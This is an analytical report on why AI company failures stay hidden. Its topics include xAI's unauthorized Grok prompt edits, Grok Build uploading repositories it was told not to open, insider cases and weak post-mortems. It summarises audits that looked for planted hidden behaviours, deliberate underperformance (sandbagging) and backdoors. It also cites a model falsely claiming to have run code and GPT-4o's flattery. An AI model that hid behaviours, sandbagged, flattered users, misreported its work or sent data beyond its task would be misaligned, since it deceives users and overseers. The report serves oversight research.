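The servers in the first row were set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could read much longer texts. At first, very few ordinary requests went to them by mistake. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how traffic was spread across machines, and the number jumped. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who was sent to a wrong server tended to stay there. Some people got a run of bad answers while their colleagues got none, so their reports contradicted each other.

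The word-picking bug was even harder to find. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software then picks one of the more likely words. On some of Anthropic's machines, two parts of this calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different words as most likely, so the most likely word was occasionally dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain sizes of batch (the group of requests that a machine handles together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could appear or disappear when an engineer turned on debugging tools.

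Anthropic opened its investigation in late August and fixed the routing on September 4, thirty days after the fault began. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, shows that the company did not announce it had found the root causes until September 12, more than five weeks after the oldest bug appeared.

The company says this took so long because its tests missed the damage, partly since Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and early complaints looked like the ones any popular product gets.

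We can add complaints to the notice-rate model. Take 10,000 replies an hour again, and suppose users complain about 0.1% of normal replies and 0.2% of degraded ones (both rates are invented). Normal replies then bring in about ten complaints an hour. If 0.8% of replies are degraded, the fault adds 0.08 complaints an hour, or about 58 in a month, to a total of some 7,200. That total varies by about 85 through chance alone, so the increase would be lost in the normal variation. If 16% are degraded, the fault adds 38 complaints in a single day to the usual 240, which vary by about 15 through chance, and somebody looking at a chart should see the increase. Something close to this happened on August 29, when complaints spiked as the share of degraded replies began to climb, although Anthropic did not immediately connect the spike with the change in traffic.

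The Thai characters were the exception, because they are as out of place in an English answer as South Africa is in an answer about baseball statistics. Anthropic rolled back the faulty setting after eight days, compared with thirty for the routing fault. The comparison isn't clean, since the investigation was already under way by then, but it does suggest that one absurd symptom helps more in finding a fault than many mildly disappointing ones.

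### Behavior that appears only on rare inputs

Training can also leave a model with a behavior that appears only in particular circumstances, such as when a user mentions a certain employer. In the notice-rate model, such a behavior affects a very small share of replies.

A developer's tests easily miss a rare behavior. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions, while models in use handle billions. Suppose a behavior has a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in each answer. A test with 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of catching it, while a bot that posts 10,000 replies an hour has a 91% chance of producing it within a day.

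A few very bad questions often account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore estimated how likely each test question was to get a harmful answer, even if it hadn't got one, and extended the trend among the ten worst to larger numbers of questions. With 900 test questions, they could forecast the risk from 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse cases. This helps a company that already knows which behavior it fears. Outsiders usually don't know which behavior to look for, and even when it appears in public, someone has to recognize it.

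Several experiments have measured how often testers find a hidden behavior in a model. The researchers plant the behavior themselves, so they know the right answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set, with 56 models and 14 different behaviors, among them a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers had trained the models not to confess. The tester was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It questioned each model at length and then submitted ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent made sixteen attempts at each model with each set of tools.

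With only ordinary chat, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had another model write varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models that hid their behavior best, it averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

The agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which show up in ordinary replies. It also found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. But one group of models was skeptical of AI regulation only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of the experiment, the agent found this skepticism in just 1 of 16 runs by chatting, because it usually didn't ask about legislation. With a tool that reads the model's internal activity, it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, because the tool showed features related to government and regulation,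 which gave the agent a subject to ask about.

These rates probably overstate what Grok's users could do, because the agent had been told there was something to find and had ten guesses. But the agent was weak at investigating by the standards of late 2026, and people have sometimes done better. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

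Human experts did badly in a harder exercise at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave testers five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in some tests. After 160 hours, the testers had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the underperformers and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, they got two right, slightly worse than chance. This was close to a worst case, because a second team had tried to fool the testers and had given the harmless models distracting habits, such as a fondness for double negatives. Still, anyone who studies Grok from outside could make similar false accusations, because it has many odd habits and most of them are probably not evidence of anything.

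Letting a model talk freely doesn't help much in finding a hidden change. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a planted Harry Potter obsession. The researchers had it write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the obsession.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on tampered models, describes a test of an automated scanner on 125 language models, about half of which had been altered to give a set response to a set phrase. The scanner scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, while earlier methods averaged 0.61. Testers who know what form the tampering takes can therefore often find it, but a political slant or a bias in the owner's favor has no set phrase to look for.

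The most promising recent method doesn't depend on finding the right question. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared five models that each had a hidden behavior, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning, with five similar models without it. They first tried ten tricks for getting a model to reveal its hidden behavior, collecting 100 answers per model for each trick. The two groups appeared to reveal such behavior at indistinguishable rates. The researchers then briefly trained every model on blatant examples of the suspected behavior, letting only a small part of its weights change. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behavior picked it up faster.

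The method also worked on behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran. An earlier team had needed a large automated search to find prompts that bring this out. Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights on examples and compared the result with full training. The model reached 64% of the full effect for falsely claiming to have run code. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had found in the model.

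The tester still has to suspect a particular behavior before preparing the examples, and needs permission to train the model. The researchers have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Someone who can only tag @grok under a post has to rely on chat, which revealed the skepticism about AI regulation in one of sixteen attempts.

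## Internal failures that leave no output trace, and how many there may be

Some failures inside an AI company don't affect the model's replies. Suppose an engineer at xAI opens a stranger's private chat and reads what she has told Grok about her divorce. Grok's replies to her would stay the same, so she couldn't find out by questioning it. The only evidence would be in an access log on the company's servers, if the company keeps one.

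### Who could know, and from what record

| Failure | Who could know | What record would exist |
|---|---|---|
| Reading user data without permission | The employee, and security staff who check access | A log of who opened which user's data |
| Altering test results or logs | The employee, and any colleague who saw the originals or repeats the test | The model's raw answers, backups, the file's edit history |
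| Skipping a required safety test | The release team and whoever approved the launch | A release with no matching test report |
| Mishandling stored data | Engineers who run the storage, and sometimes the users who sent the data | Storage settings and transfer logs |
| Changing a model used only inside the company | The staff who work with it | The deployment log and saved conversations |
| A bad change reverted before anyone notices | Whoever made it and whoever reverted it | Two entries in the change history, and the replies sent in between |

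Tampering with test results is hard to prove, even for people inside the company. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 15 of 500 questions about biological weapons, a failure rate of 3%. An employee who deletes 12 of the bad answers brings the rate down to 0.6%. The report looks normal, and the deleted answers may exist only in a backup that nobody has a reason to open.

If a company skips a safety test, users may eventually see that the model is unsafe, but they can't tell whether the company skipped the test, ran it and ignored the result, or ran it and got a misleading pass. Each of these failures needs a different remedy.

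A change to an internal model can reach the public indirectly. If an engineer tells the company's own coding assistant to stop flagging a certain security flaw, the public Grok stays the same, but the flaw might turn up in a product months later, when hardly anyone would connect it with the instruction.

Reverted changes are a borderline case because they affect replies for a while. If an engineer edited the prompt, disliked the results and restored the old text twenty minutes later, the reply bot would have posted about 4,400 replies in between at its autumn 2025 rate. Those replies may still be on X, but nobody would have a reason to search them for a subtle fault.

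Three cases at xAI surfaced without any help from Grok's replies. They came out through network traffic, a security log and a lawsuit.

### The Grok Build uploads

Grok Build, xAI's coding program, runs on the user's computer and works inside a project's repository, which includes the history of every change. In July 2026 a pseudonymous researcher published *What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI* (cereblab, 2026), an analysis of the data the program sends out. The researcher had routed the program's traffic through a proxy, software that sits between a computer and the internet and can record everything that passes.

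In one test, the researcher cereblab put a file with a unique marker into a project, then told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to open any files. Grok Build uploaded the whole repository anyway. Cereblab could rebuild the project from the recorded upload, including the marker and the full version history. A second, unrelated project gave the same result. The history matters because developers who delete a password from a file often forget that older versions still contain it.

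Another test used a 12 GB repository of random data. By the time the researcher stopped recording, Grok Build had sent 5.10 GiB of it (about 5.5 GB) to storage, while the model had received only 192 KB. Press coverage highlighted this ratio, which cereblab put at about 27,800 to one, but it mostly reflects the size of the repository, and an ordinary project would produce a much smaller one. The marker is better evidence because it came from a file that the user had told the program to leave alone.

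When Grok Build read a file containing passwords, it also sent the passwords without redacting them. Turning off "Improve the model", the setting that lets the company train on users' data, did not stop the uploads.

These findings have limits, most of which cereblab listed. The analysis covered one version of the program and did not show that the company trained on anybody's code. A recording made on the user's side also could not show whether an employee had opened the files after they arrived.

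The uploads were also easy to miss, even for someone looking for them. The researcher at first concluded that the large uploads had failed and never left the machine, because the measurement followed only one process and could miss a separate one that sent the data. Others then checked their own computers. In a comment under the analysis, a user called wetlink reported log entries for 339 queued uploads from four repositories. In one session, the "repository" was the user's entire home directory.

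The company, by then called SpaceXAI, acted quickly once the analysis was published. According to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026), the uploads appeared to stop without users installing an update. cereblab found that the company had changed a setting on its own servers. Users had no say in the change, and the company could have reversed it just as easily.

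In its public reply, the company emphasized that it kept no code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements. According to a fuller version of the statement in CBINEWS's *Grok Build被曝上传完整代码仓库至云端，xAI紧急修复但隐私争议未消* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, other users could type /privacy to turn off data retention and delete what the program had already sent. cereblab tested the command and objected that it controls what the company keeps but does not affect what leaves the computer.

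Musk went further and promised that all user data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". According to CBINEWS, he also asked users to keep sharing data because it helps with debugging. Axios noted that it was still unclear how many people the uploads had affected, how long the company had stored the files, whether anyone had accessed them and how customers could verify the deletion. The company could presumably answer most of these questions from its records.

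After the company published the program's source code, Willison (2026) found remnants of the upload code that seemed to have been disabled. This is better evidence than a promise that the uploads have stopped, but it doesn't show what happened to the copies the company already had.

Grok Build's repository uploads were probably not an unauthorized change. The program had a dedicated upload component with its own queue and a named storage location, so somebody designed it, and it's hard to believe that no colleague knew. The failure was that xAI collected far more than the task needed and didn't make that clear to users. The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI's cloud* reports that the company had marketed the tool as not transmitting code. If so, the marketing staff either didn't know how the product worked or knowingly misdescribed it.

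An outsider could discover all this only because Grok Build runs on the user's machine, where the user can record its traffic. People who chat with the Grok app know they are sending their words to the company, but they can't observe anything an employee later does with those words on its servers.

### An engineer who copied xAI's files

Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first twenty or so engineers, helped train Grok and had access to components across the company's technology. In its *Complaint* (2025), filed in a California federal court on August 28, xAI accused him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on July 25. It alleged that he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs to hide what he did. He had accepted a job at OpenAI and resigned three days after the alleged copying.

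xAI found out on August 11, during a routine review of security software logs, according to the complaint as reported in Bloomberg's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says*. By then seventeen days had passed, and Li had been gone for ten of them. The public learned of it another seventeen days later, when xAI sued. Throughout those five weeks, there was nothing for Grok's users to notice.

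These are xAI's allegations, though the company also says Li admitted the copying in a handwritten document with his lawyer present. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's related trade secret suit against OpenAI in June 2026 because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. That ruling was about OpenAI's conduct and doesn't settle what Li did.

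If xAI's account is right, deleting the logs on the laptop didn't work because the security software had a record of its own.

The case also became public because xAI was the victim, which is not true of most insider failures. xAI wanted its files back and needed a court order to get them. If it had instead found an employee reading users' private chats, a public complaint would have brought it bad press and probably lawsuits. The insider cases that xAI has made public are therefore likely to be the ones that hurt xAI, so they are a poor guide to how often its staff harm users.

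### Devin Kim's lawsuit

Devin Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built tools that its researchers used to collect training data and test models. xAI fired him on September 15, 2025. In June 2026 he sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court, alleging that they retaliated against him for raising safety concerns. His lawyers' filing, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), contains one side's allegations.

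Kim alleges that he repeatedly warned colleagues that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and that he asked for stronger tests and for training to make it refuse. His supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly answered that "AI safety is useless" and, on another occasion, that "AI will kill us all anyway".

In the summer of 2025, Kim studied Grok's political and racial biases with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. Kim says he found that the latest model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups. He says he sent a written report to the legal department in August and later presented the findings to Musk. He and Hendrycks planned a demonstration for the week of September 15. Kim alleges that on Monday, September 15, Ba told him the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him, even though Hendrycks objected by phone.

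An outsider could in principle have found such a bias by comparing many answers, much as the New York Times did for Grok's politics. But even a very large set of answers would not have shown that an employee had already reported the bias, or what management did with the report.

In one paragraph of the complaint, Kim alleges that around August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing that European Union rules required, until Musk had to intervene. The paragraph doesn't specify the tests, the misrepresented aspects, or whether the testing then took place. Someone who used Grok Code 1 to fix a web page could not have known about any of this. If it happened, the evidence is in the company's internal description of the model and in messages between a few senior people. The public first heard of it about ten months later, through a former employee's lawsuit.

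Kim also contradicts xAI about July. xAI blamed the antisemitic replies on old lines that an update had attached by accident, but Kim attributes them in his complaint to "clumsy and inappropriate instructions" with which xAI meant to correct a possible bias in the Grok 4 models. This sounds more like the deliberate edit of July 6 than the old lines, though he doesn't say which wording he means. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone also wrote the old lines for a purpose.

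Kim's account warrants caution. He is asking for damages, and he alleges that xAI fired him partly to keep his shares from vesting. Hendrycks, his most important named witness, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. It announced Kim as its president the week before he sued, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. But Kim gives names and dates and describes a written report that several people received, details the company could refute if they were false. A court could order xAI to hand over the report, although the company might argue that a document sent to its lawyers is confidential.

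xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters. In October 2026, Kim repeated his claims at a New York City Council hearing and added that the company had pressured him to bypass safety features. Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports that Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a government relations manager at SpaceX, testified that she did not know about his firing. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters she believed that was a lie. A manager in another part of a large group may well not know why xAI dismissed an engineer, though the press had covered the lawsuit four months earlier. Either way, her answer is not a denial of what Kim alleges.

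Kim also alleges that most of the safety team left xAI after he did. If so, the company lost the employees most likely to notice a skipped test or an altered result.

### Estimating the hidden number

How many failures never surface? Start with those that could show in replies, and call their visibility probability *p*. If *N* such failures happen, outsiders should notice about *N* × *p* of them. If outsiders have noticed *k*, the total is roughly *k*/*p*, and the number still hidden is

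*k*(1 − *p*)/*p*

xAI has acknowledged two unauthorized changes, those of February and May 2025, so *k* is 2. A reader who wants to include the July update can use 3.

| Visibility probability | Hidden failures if *k* = 2 | Hidden failures if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 27 |
| 0.02 | 98 | 147 |

Two hidden failures would bring xAI's total for the year to four, while 98 would bring it to 100, or about two unapproved changes going live each week. Outsiders can't determine *p* from the public record, because the two failures that people noticed are equally compatible with four failures that were easy to spot and a hundred that were nearly invisible. To find out, they would need to learn the total from another source, such as xAI's change logs.

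The known cases are a poor guide to *p*, because conspicuous changes are more likely to be discovered. People know about the May change, for example, because it was almost impossible to miss.

In *AuditBench*, an AI agent using ordinary chat found planted behaviors in about a third of its runs. Using that rate as *p* would put the hidden number at about four, but the rate may not apply to a prompt edit that somebody quickly reverts, because the researchers trained the planted behaviors to last.

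Even if *p* were known exactly, the number of hidden failures would still be very uncertain, because only two failures have been seen. If *p* were 0.1, two sightings would be compatible with anything from 1 to 67 hidden failures at the 95% confidence level.

The formula also leaves out failures that never affect a reply, because their visibility probability is zero and dividing by zero gives no estimate. Suppose xAI had ten faulty prompt changes in a year, of which users noticed two, and thirty cases of employees reading private chats. Even someone who knew that *p* was 0.2 for prompt changes, and correctly calculated that eight more were hidden, would miss the thirty privacy violations.

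A 0.02 chance of being noticed is surely too low for a prompt change that makes a public bot talk nonsense for hours, and 0.5 is surely too high for a slight slant in the private app. A single figure for all of xAI's failures would depend mostly on how many there were of each kind, which nobody outside the company knows.

xAI could measure part of this itself. It could plant, say, twenty harmless oddities in the reply bot over a year, such as an unusual spelling in 1% of replies, and count how many users reported. If they caught four, *p* for that sort of oddity would be about 0.2. Users might reasonably dislike being the test subjects, and the result would apply only to failures that resemble the planted ones.

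### Borrowing a rate from another industry

Banks, airlines and hospitals have worried about insiders and unapproved changes for much longer than AI companies have, but it is hard to apply their rates to xAI, first because it's unclear which changes to count. Suppose that elsewhere one change in 1,000 goes live without approval (an invented figure). If the rate applies only to prompt changes and xAI makes 50 a month, it would have about one unapproved change every twenty months. If the rate applies to all software changes and xAI makes 5,000 a month, it would have sixty a year. xAI has not published how many changes of either kind it makes.

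Such a rate would also count only the violations that the other organization detected. A hospital that checks every access to patient files will find more snooping than one that never checks, so its recorded rate will be higher even if its staff snoop no more often.

The controls also differ. An organization that can measure its unapproved changes usually has a system that compares what is running with the approved version, and that system probably discourages such changes. By its own account, xAI had a review process in May 2025 that an employee could get around. A rate from a well-controlled bank would therefore more likely be too low for xAI than too high, though a small company where few employees can edit the prompt might also have fewer opportunities for unapproved changes.

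Auditors could check xAI the way they can check a bank, by comparing a sample of live software with the approved versions. This would give a rate of unauthorized changes based on xAI's own systems rather than another organization's.

### What a second list would add

Biologists can estimate a hidden total, such as the number of fish in a lake, without knowing *p* in advance. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

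For company failures, two lists from different sources take the place of the two catches. Imagine that journalists have found three failures and a group of former employees has described four, with two failures on both lists. The journalists caught two of the employees' four, so they seem to catch about half of all failures. Their three should then be half of the total, which makes six. In general,

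total ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / overlap

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists. Here that is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6. The two lists together contain five different failures, so one is still hidden.

With lists this short, the answer depends heavily on a single case:

| Failures on both lists | Estimated total | Already known | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
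| 0 | No estimate | 7 | Unknown |

Deciding whether two entries describe the same failure can therefore matter more than the arithmetic. For example, a former employee who remembers "the night the prompt went wrong in July" might mean the edit of July 6 or the update of July 7.

The bigger difficulty is that the method assumes the lists are independent, so that a failure's presence on one doesn't make it more or less likely to be on the other. This is rarely true for AI companies. For example, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that could be compared with the news as a second list. Its entries include *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026) and *xAI Faces Lawsuit Over Unsafe AI Practices and Harmful Content Generation* (2026). But the entry on Kim's lawsuit is an AI-generated summary based on a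 news article. Comparing those two entries with the press coverage gives 2 × 2 / 2 = 2, which would suggest that no failures are hidden, but the lists match only because the monitor draws on the news.

Sources that influence each other in this way make the estimate too low. This also happens when former employees talk to reporters, and when reporters ask former employees about a story that is already public.

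The estimate can also be too high. Users of X notice strange posts, while xAI's security staff notice copied files, so their lists might never overlap, even if each were nearly complete for its own kind of failure. The May change would be on the users' list and the Li case on the security staff's, and the formula would produce either a huge total or no estimate.

A random audit would make a much better second list, because every change would have the same chance of selection whether or not the press or the staff had already noticed it. Suppose the auditor finds ten unapproved changes in the sample, and xAI's own incident list includes four of them. The company's list then probably covers about 40% of all unapproved changes, and dividing its length by 0.4 gives an estimate of the total.

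Even then, the auditor can draw only from changes that the company's systems recorded. If a manager verbally tells an engineer to skip a test, and the engineer reports that the test was done, the change log will contain nothing unusual and X users will see no sign of the failure. Neither list would include it, however long the lists became, and a third list would help only if it came from someone who heard the instruction.

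## What xAI disclosed and what it left out

xAI could simply tell outsiders much of what they can't work out for themselves about the 2025 changes. Technology companies often do this in a post-mortem, a written account of what went wrong, why, and what the company changed. xAI never published a full one. For February there are only Babuschkin's posts on X. For May there is a short statement from the company account, and for July a brief notice followed by a longer apology.

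### The three statements side by side

A full post-mortem would cover at least these ten items.

| Item | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of the change | Absent | Given | Given |
| Exact text | Partly given: xAI confirmed a line that users had found | Absent | Given |
| Who made it | Partly given: an unnamed former OpenAI employee | Absent | Absent |
| Who approved it | Partly given: nobody, or a reviewer who missed it | Partly given: nobody, by implication | Absent |
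| How review failed | Partly given: the line slipped through before a larger update | Absent | Absent |
| Number of replies affected | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| How and by whom it was detected | Given: users found it | Absent | Partly given: staff noticed, and users' feedback helped |
| Cause | Given: an employee reacted to negative posts | Partly given: a prompt edit, with no motive | Given: a code update attached old lines |
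| Fix | Partly given: xAI removed the line but announced no new procedure | Partly given: xAI reversed the edit and promised unspecified checks | Given: xAI deleted the lines and described new tests and tools |
| Proof of the fix | Absent | Partly given: a public copy of the prompt | Partly given: xAI described its tests but published no results |

Some of these marks are debatable. A stricter reader could mark the July cause as only partly given, because the old lines can't explain the reply about "Jewish executives" that Grok posted the day before the update.

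Over those five months, xAI began to disclose more about its software and less about its people. In February, Babuschkin publicly described where the employee had worked before, what they were thinking and how well they fitted in. In July, xAI gave the wording of the old instructions and the minute it switched the bot off, but did not say who wrote, tested or approved the update. The company may have learned from the criticism of Babuschkin's posts, which would be a decent reason to leave out a name, but it also left out the whole chain of decisions behind the update.

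### What a reader of the May statement still can't tell

xAI wrote in May that a modification "was made" and that its review process "was circumvented", in the text that VentureBeat reprinted. Neither phrase has a person in it. Engadget noticed that the company also didn't say what had happened to the staff involved.

xAI could have filled most of this gap without naming anyone. "An engineer who maintained the reply bot, acting alone" is about as anonymous as "two engineers, on a manager's instructions". The difference matters a great deal for the remedy. A second reviewer would probably have stopped the lone engineer, but a reviewer who worked for the same manager might well have approved the edit.

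How the change got past review matters just as much. If someone used an emergency override, xAI would have to restrict it, but new software wouldn't help much if an inattentive colleague approved the change. xAI promised "additional checks and measures" without saying how the change got past review, so outsiders can't judge whether the checks fit the failure.

xAI also never said how many replies the changes affected, although it could probably have produced a reasonable count in an afternoon. For the May change, an engineer could search everything Grok posted between 3:15 a.m. and the fix for "South Africa" and "Boer", then exclude replies to users who had asked about those topics. View counts would also be useful, since one reply under a popular post can reach more people than a thousand replies that hardly anyone opens. Outsiders can't easily do this count now because many of the replies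 have been deleted. Anthropic published similar figures for its routing fault, giving the share of requests affected at the start and in the worst hour.

xAI promised better checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, but it doesn't appear to have published any later account of what it built, when the checks took effect, or whether anyone has tried to get round them since. Less than eight weeks after the promise, Grok was praising Hitler. That doesn't prove xAI broke its promise, because the checks were for edits to the prompt and the July lines arrived through a code update. The checks could have worked as designed without stopping them.

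There is some reason to wonder whether xAI had enough staff for the monitoring team. In a letter to SpaceX's investors, former OpenAI employees cited a Washington Post report that xAI had just "two or three" people working on safety as of January 2026, according to an article on the site of Encode AI, an advocacy group. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four people working forty-hour weeks. The monitors may have worked in another department, such as content moderation at X, or the Post's figure may have covered only researchers. Otherwise, the team was not what xAI had promised.

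xAI didn't say whether it had looked for other unauthorized changes, and this omission matters most for estimating how many failures went unseen. By May 15, the company knew that a person could alter the live prompt without approval and that something similar had happened in February. The obvious next step was to check every past version of the prompt for a matching approval, which might have taken a few days if the records were good. The public would have learned more from the result of that check, whether or not it turned up other changes, than from the rest of the statement.

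### Reasons to say less

xAI had some good reasons for caution. A named employee would probably have faced abuse from strangers, possibly for carrying out somebody else's order. Even the detail that the February employee came from OpenAI must have narrowed the field for colleagues. Lawyers also tend to advise silence while a company is deciding whether to discipline somebody, and anything it publishes can come back in a lawsuit.

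Security is also a reasonable concern, because a precise description of how somebody bypassed review would show others how to do the same. But that concern no longer applies once the company has closed the gap, and continued secrecy then mainly protects the company from having to explain why the gap existed.

Speed also matters. xAI explained the May change within about two days, when people badly wanted to know whether the bot was still under somebody's secret instructions. A complete investigation takes longer, and early explanations are often wrong. In July, xAI deleted one line from the prompt on the first evening and blamed quite different lines three days later. If a company had to answer all ten questions before saying anything, the public would wait weeks for an explanation.

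These arguments support a short first statement, but they don't explain why xAI hadn't issued a second one a year and a half later, or justify withholding a count of replies.

### How OpenAI explained its flattering model

In May, before xAI had commented, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted, "I'm sure xAI will provide a full and transparent explanation soon," and then jokingly imitated Grok by abruptly changing the subject to white genocide, Engadget reported. Altman is a competitor and an old adversary of Musk's, but OpenAI had just explained a failure of its own.

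In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it far too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, on April 29 and a much more detailed one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2.

OpenAI gave a proper timeline in its second post. It began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it started restoring the old model, which took about a day.

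OpenAI also gave a technical cause. During training, scores are used to steer a model toward preferred answers. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that the combination of this and some other changes had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

The most useful part of OpenAI's post covers the review before release. Automated tests and a small user trial had gone well, but some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, and the company had no test for flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Its remedies were to treat bad behavior as a reason to block a release, test for flattery, and let volunteers try a model first. xAI has published no comparable account of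 the review of any of its three changes.

OpenAI left things out too:

- It didn't say how many people or conversations the update had affected, although it mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.
- It didn't identify the people who decided to release the update, even by role, or say how many testers had misgivings.
- It published no test results from before or after the repair, so readers had to take its word that the new procedures worked.

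These are largely the same items that xAI omitted. Companies seem fairly willing to explain how something went wrong but much less willing to give a head count or show their evidence. OpenAI also had an easier task in one respect, because its update was an official release and it could take the blame collectively, while xAI was accusing someone.

The newsletter article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* treated the two companies more evenly, crediting xAI for publishing its prompts and OpenAI for bringing users into its tests earlier. This is fair, because although OpenAI explained its mistake better, xAI let the public inspect its prompts afterwards, at least while it kept them up to date.

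### The letter from Congress

On July 21, 2025, fourteen senators and two members of the House of Representatives wrote to Musk about Grok's antisemitic replies. All but two of them were Democrats. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025) published the letter, which asked for written answers by August 11 to five sets of questions:

1. What does xAI do to keep its models from promoting hate speech, and does it limit antisemitic material or other bias in the training data?
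2. What tests does it run before it updates Grok in public, and do any of them cover antisemitism or violence against Jews? Does it plan a version, such as a "conspiracy" Grok, for which antisemitic comments would be a feature?
3. Did it follow a different process on May 14, and which checks has it added since, as it promised?
4. Did it follow a different process for the update of July 4?
5. Were there any warning signs before either update, and if so, why did xAI go ahead?

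The lawmakers were right to follow up on the promised checks, and their last question covers a point that OpenAI had addressed voluntarily. But they made it easy for xAI to give accurate but unhelpful answers. They asked about the "update" of July 4, the day Musk announced an improved Grok, although xAI had already attributed the damage to a code change on the night of July 7. They also wrote that xAI had blamed Grok's Holocaust reply on the unauthorized modification, but xAI didn't do so in the statement they cited. They didn't ask for the text inserted in May, the role of the person who inserted it, or the number of replies affected.

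The lawmakers themselves supplied one figure, writing that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour. If Grok was posting about 13,100 replies an hour, as it did that autumn, this would be a little under 1% of them. The count covers only one expression, so the share of antisemitic replies was presumably higher.

xAI may have answered the lawmakers privately. What it published, nine days after their deadline, was a revised safety framework. In it, xAI listed tests for knowledge of biological weapons, hacking skill, dishonesty and flattery, but none for antisemitism or any other hate speech. It didn't mention the checks it had promised in May.

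### Four versions of a safety framework

A safety framework is a company's public description of how it will manage serious risks from its models. xAI has published at least four versions of its framework, and none contains a rule on who may change a system prompt or who must approve the change.

| Version | What xAI committed to after a serious incident | Access and insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | It "would perform a post-mortem" | Intends to protect Grok from theft |
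| August 2025 | It "may perform a post-mortem" | Says its protection against theft is in place |
| December 2025 | The same | Adds access based on an employee's role, and periodic audits |
| June 2026 | It will investigate causes and effects, and "may" perform a post-mortem | Names "insider threats" and limits access to what a job requires |

xAI (2025) dated the draft February 20, three days before a user publicized the rule about Musk and Trump. The company promised an updated version within three months. That deadline fell a few days after the South Africa replies, and the update came three months late.

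xAI (2025) softened several commitments in the August version. In February, it had written that it would immediately notify law enforcement of an imminent threat and would shut down a system that was making a catastrophe much more likely. The August version says only that it "may" do these things. Companies often make a draft's promises optional after legal review, so the changes may not be a reaction to the incidents in May and July. Still, it is strange to make post-mortems optional so soon after those incidents. A footnote cites OpenAI's first post on GPT-4o as evidence that flattery is a real problem.

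Neither version of the promise would have covered the Grok episodes. Both applied to events such as a loss of control over an AI system, and the draft applied only to future models. xAI's frameworks are mainly about weapons and catastrophes. The August version concentrates on requests that could lead to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, far more harm than a reply about farm attacks under a baseball post could be expected to cause.

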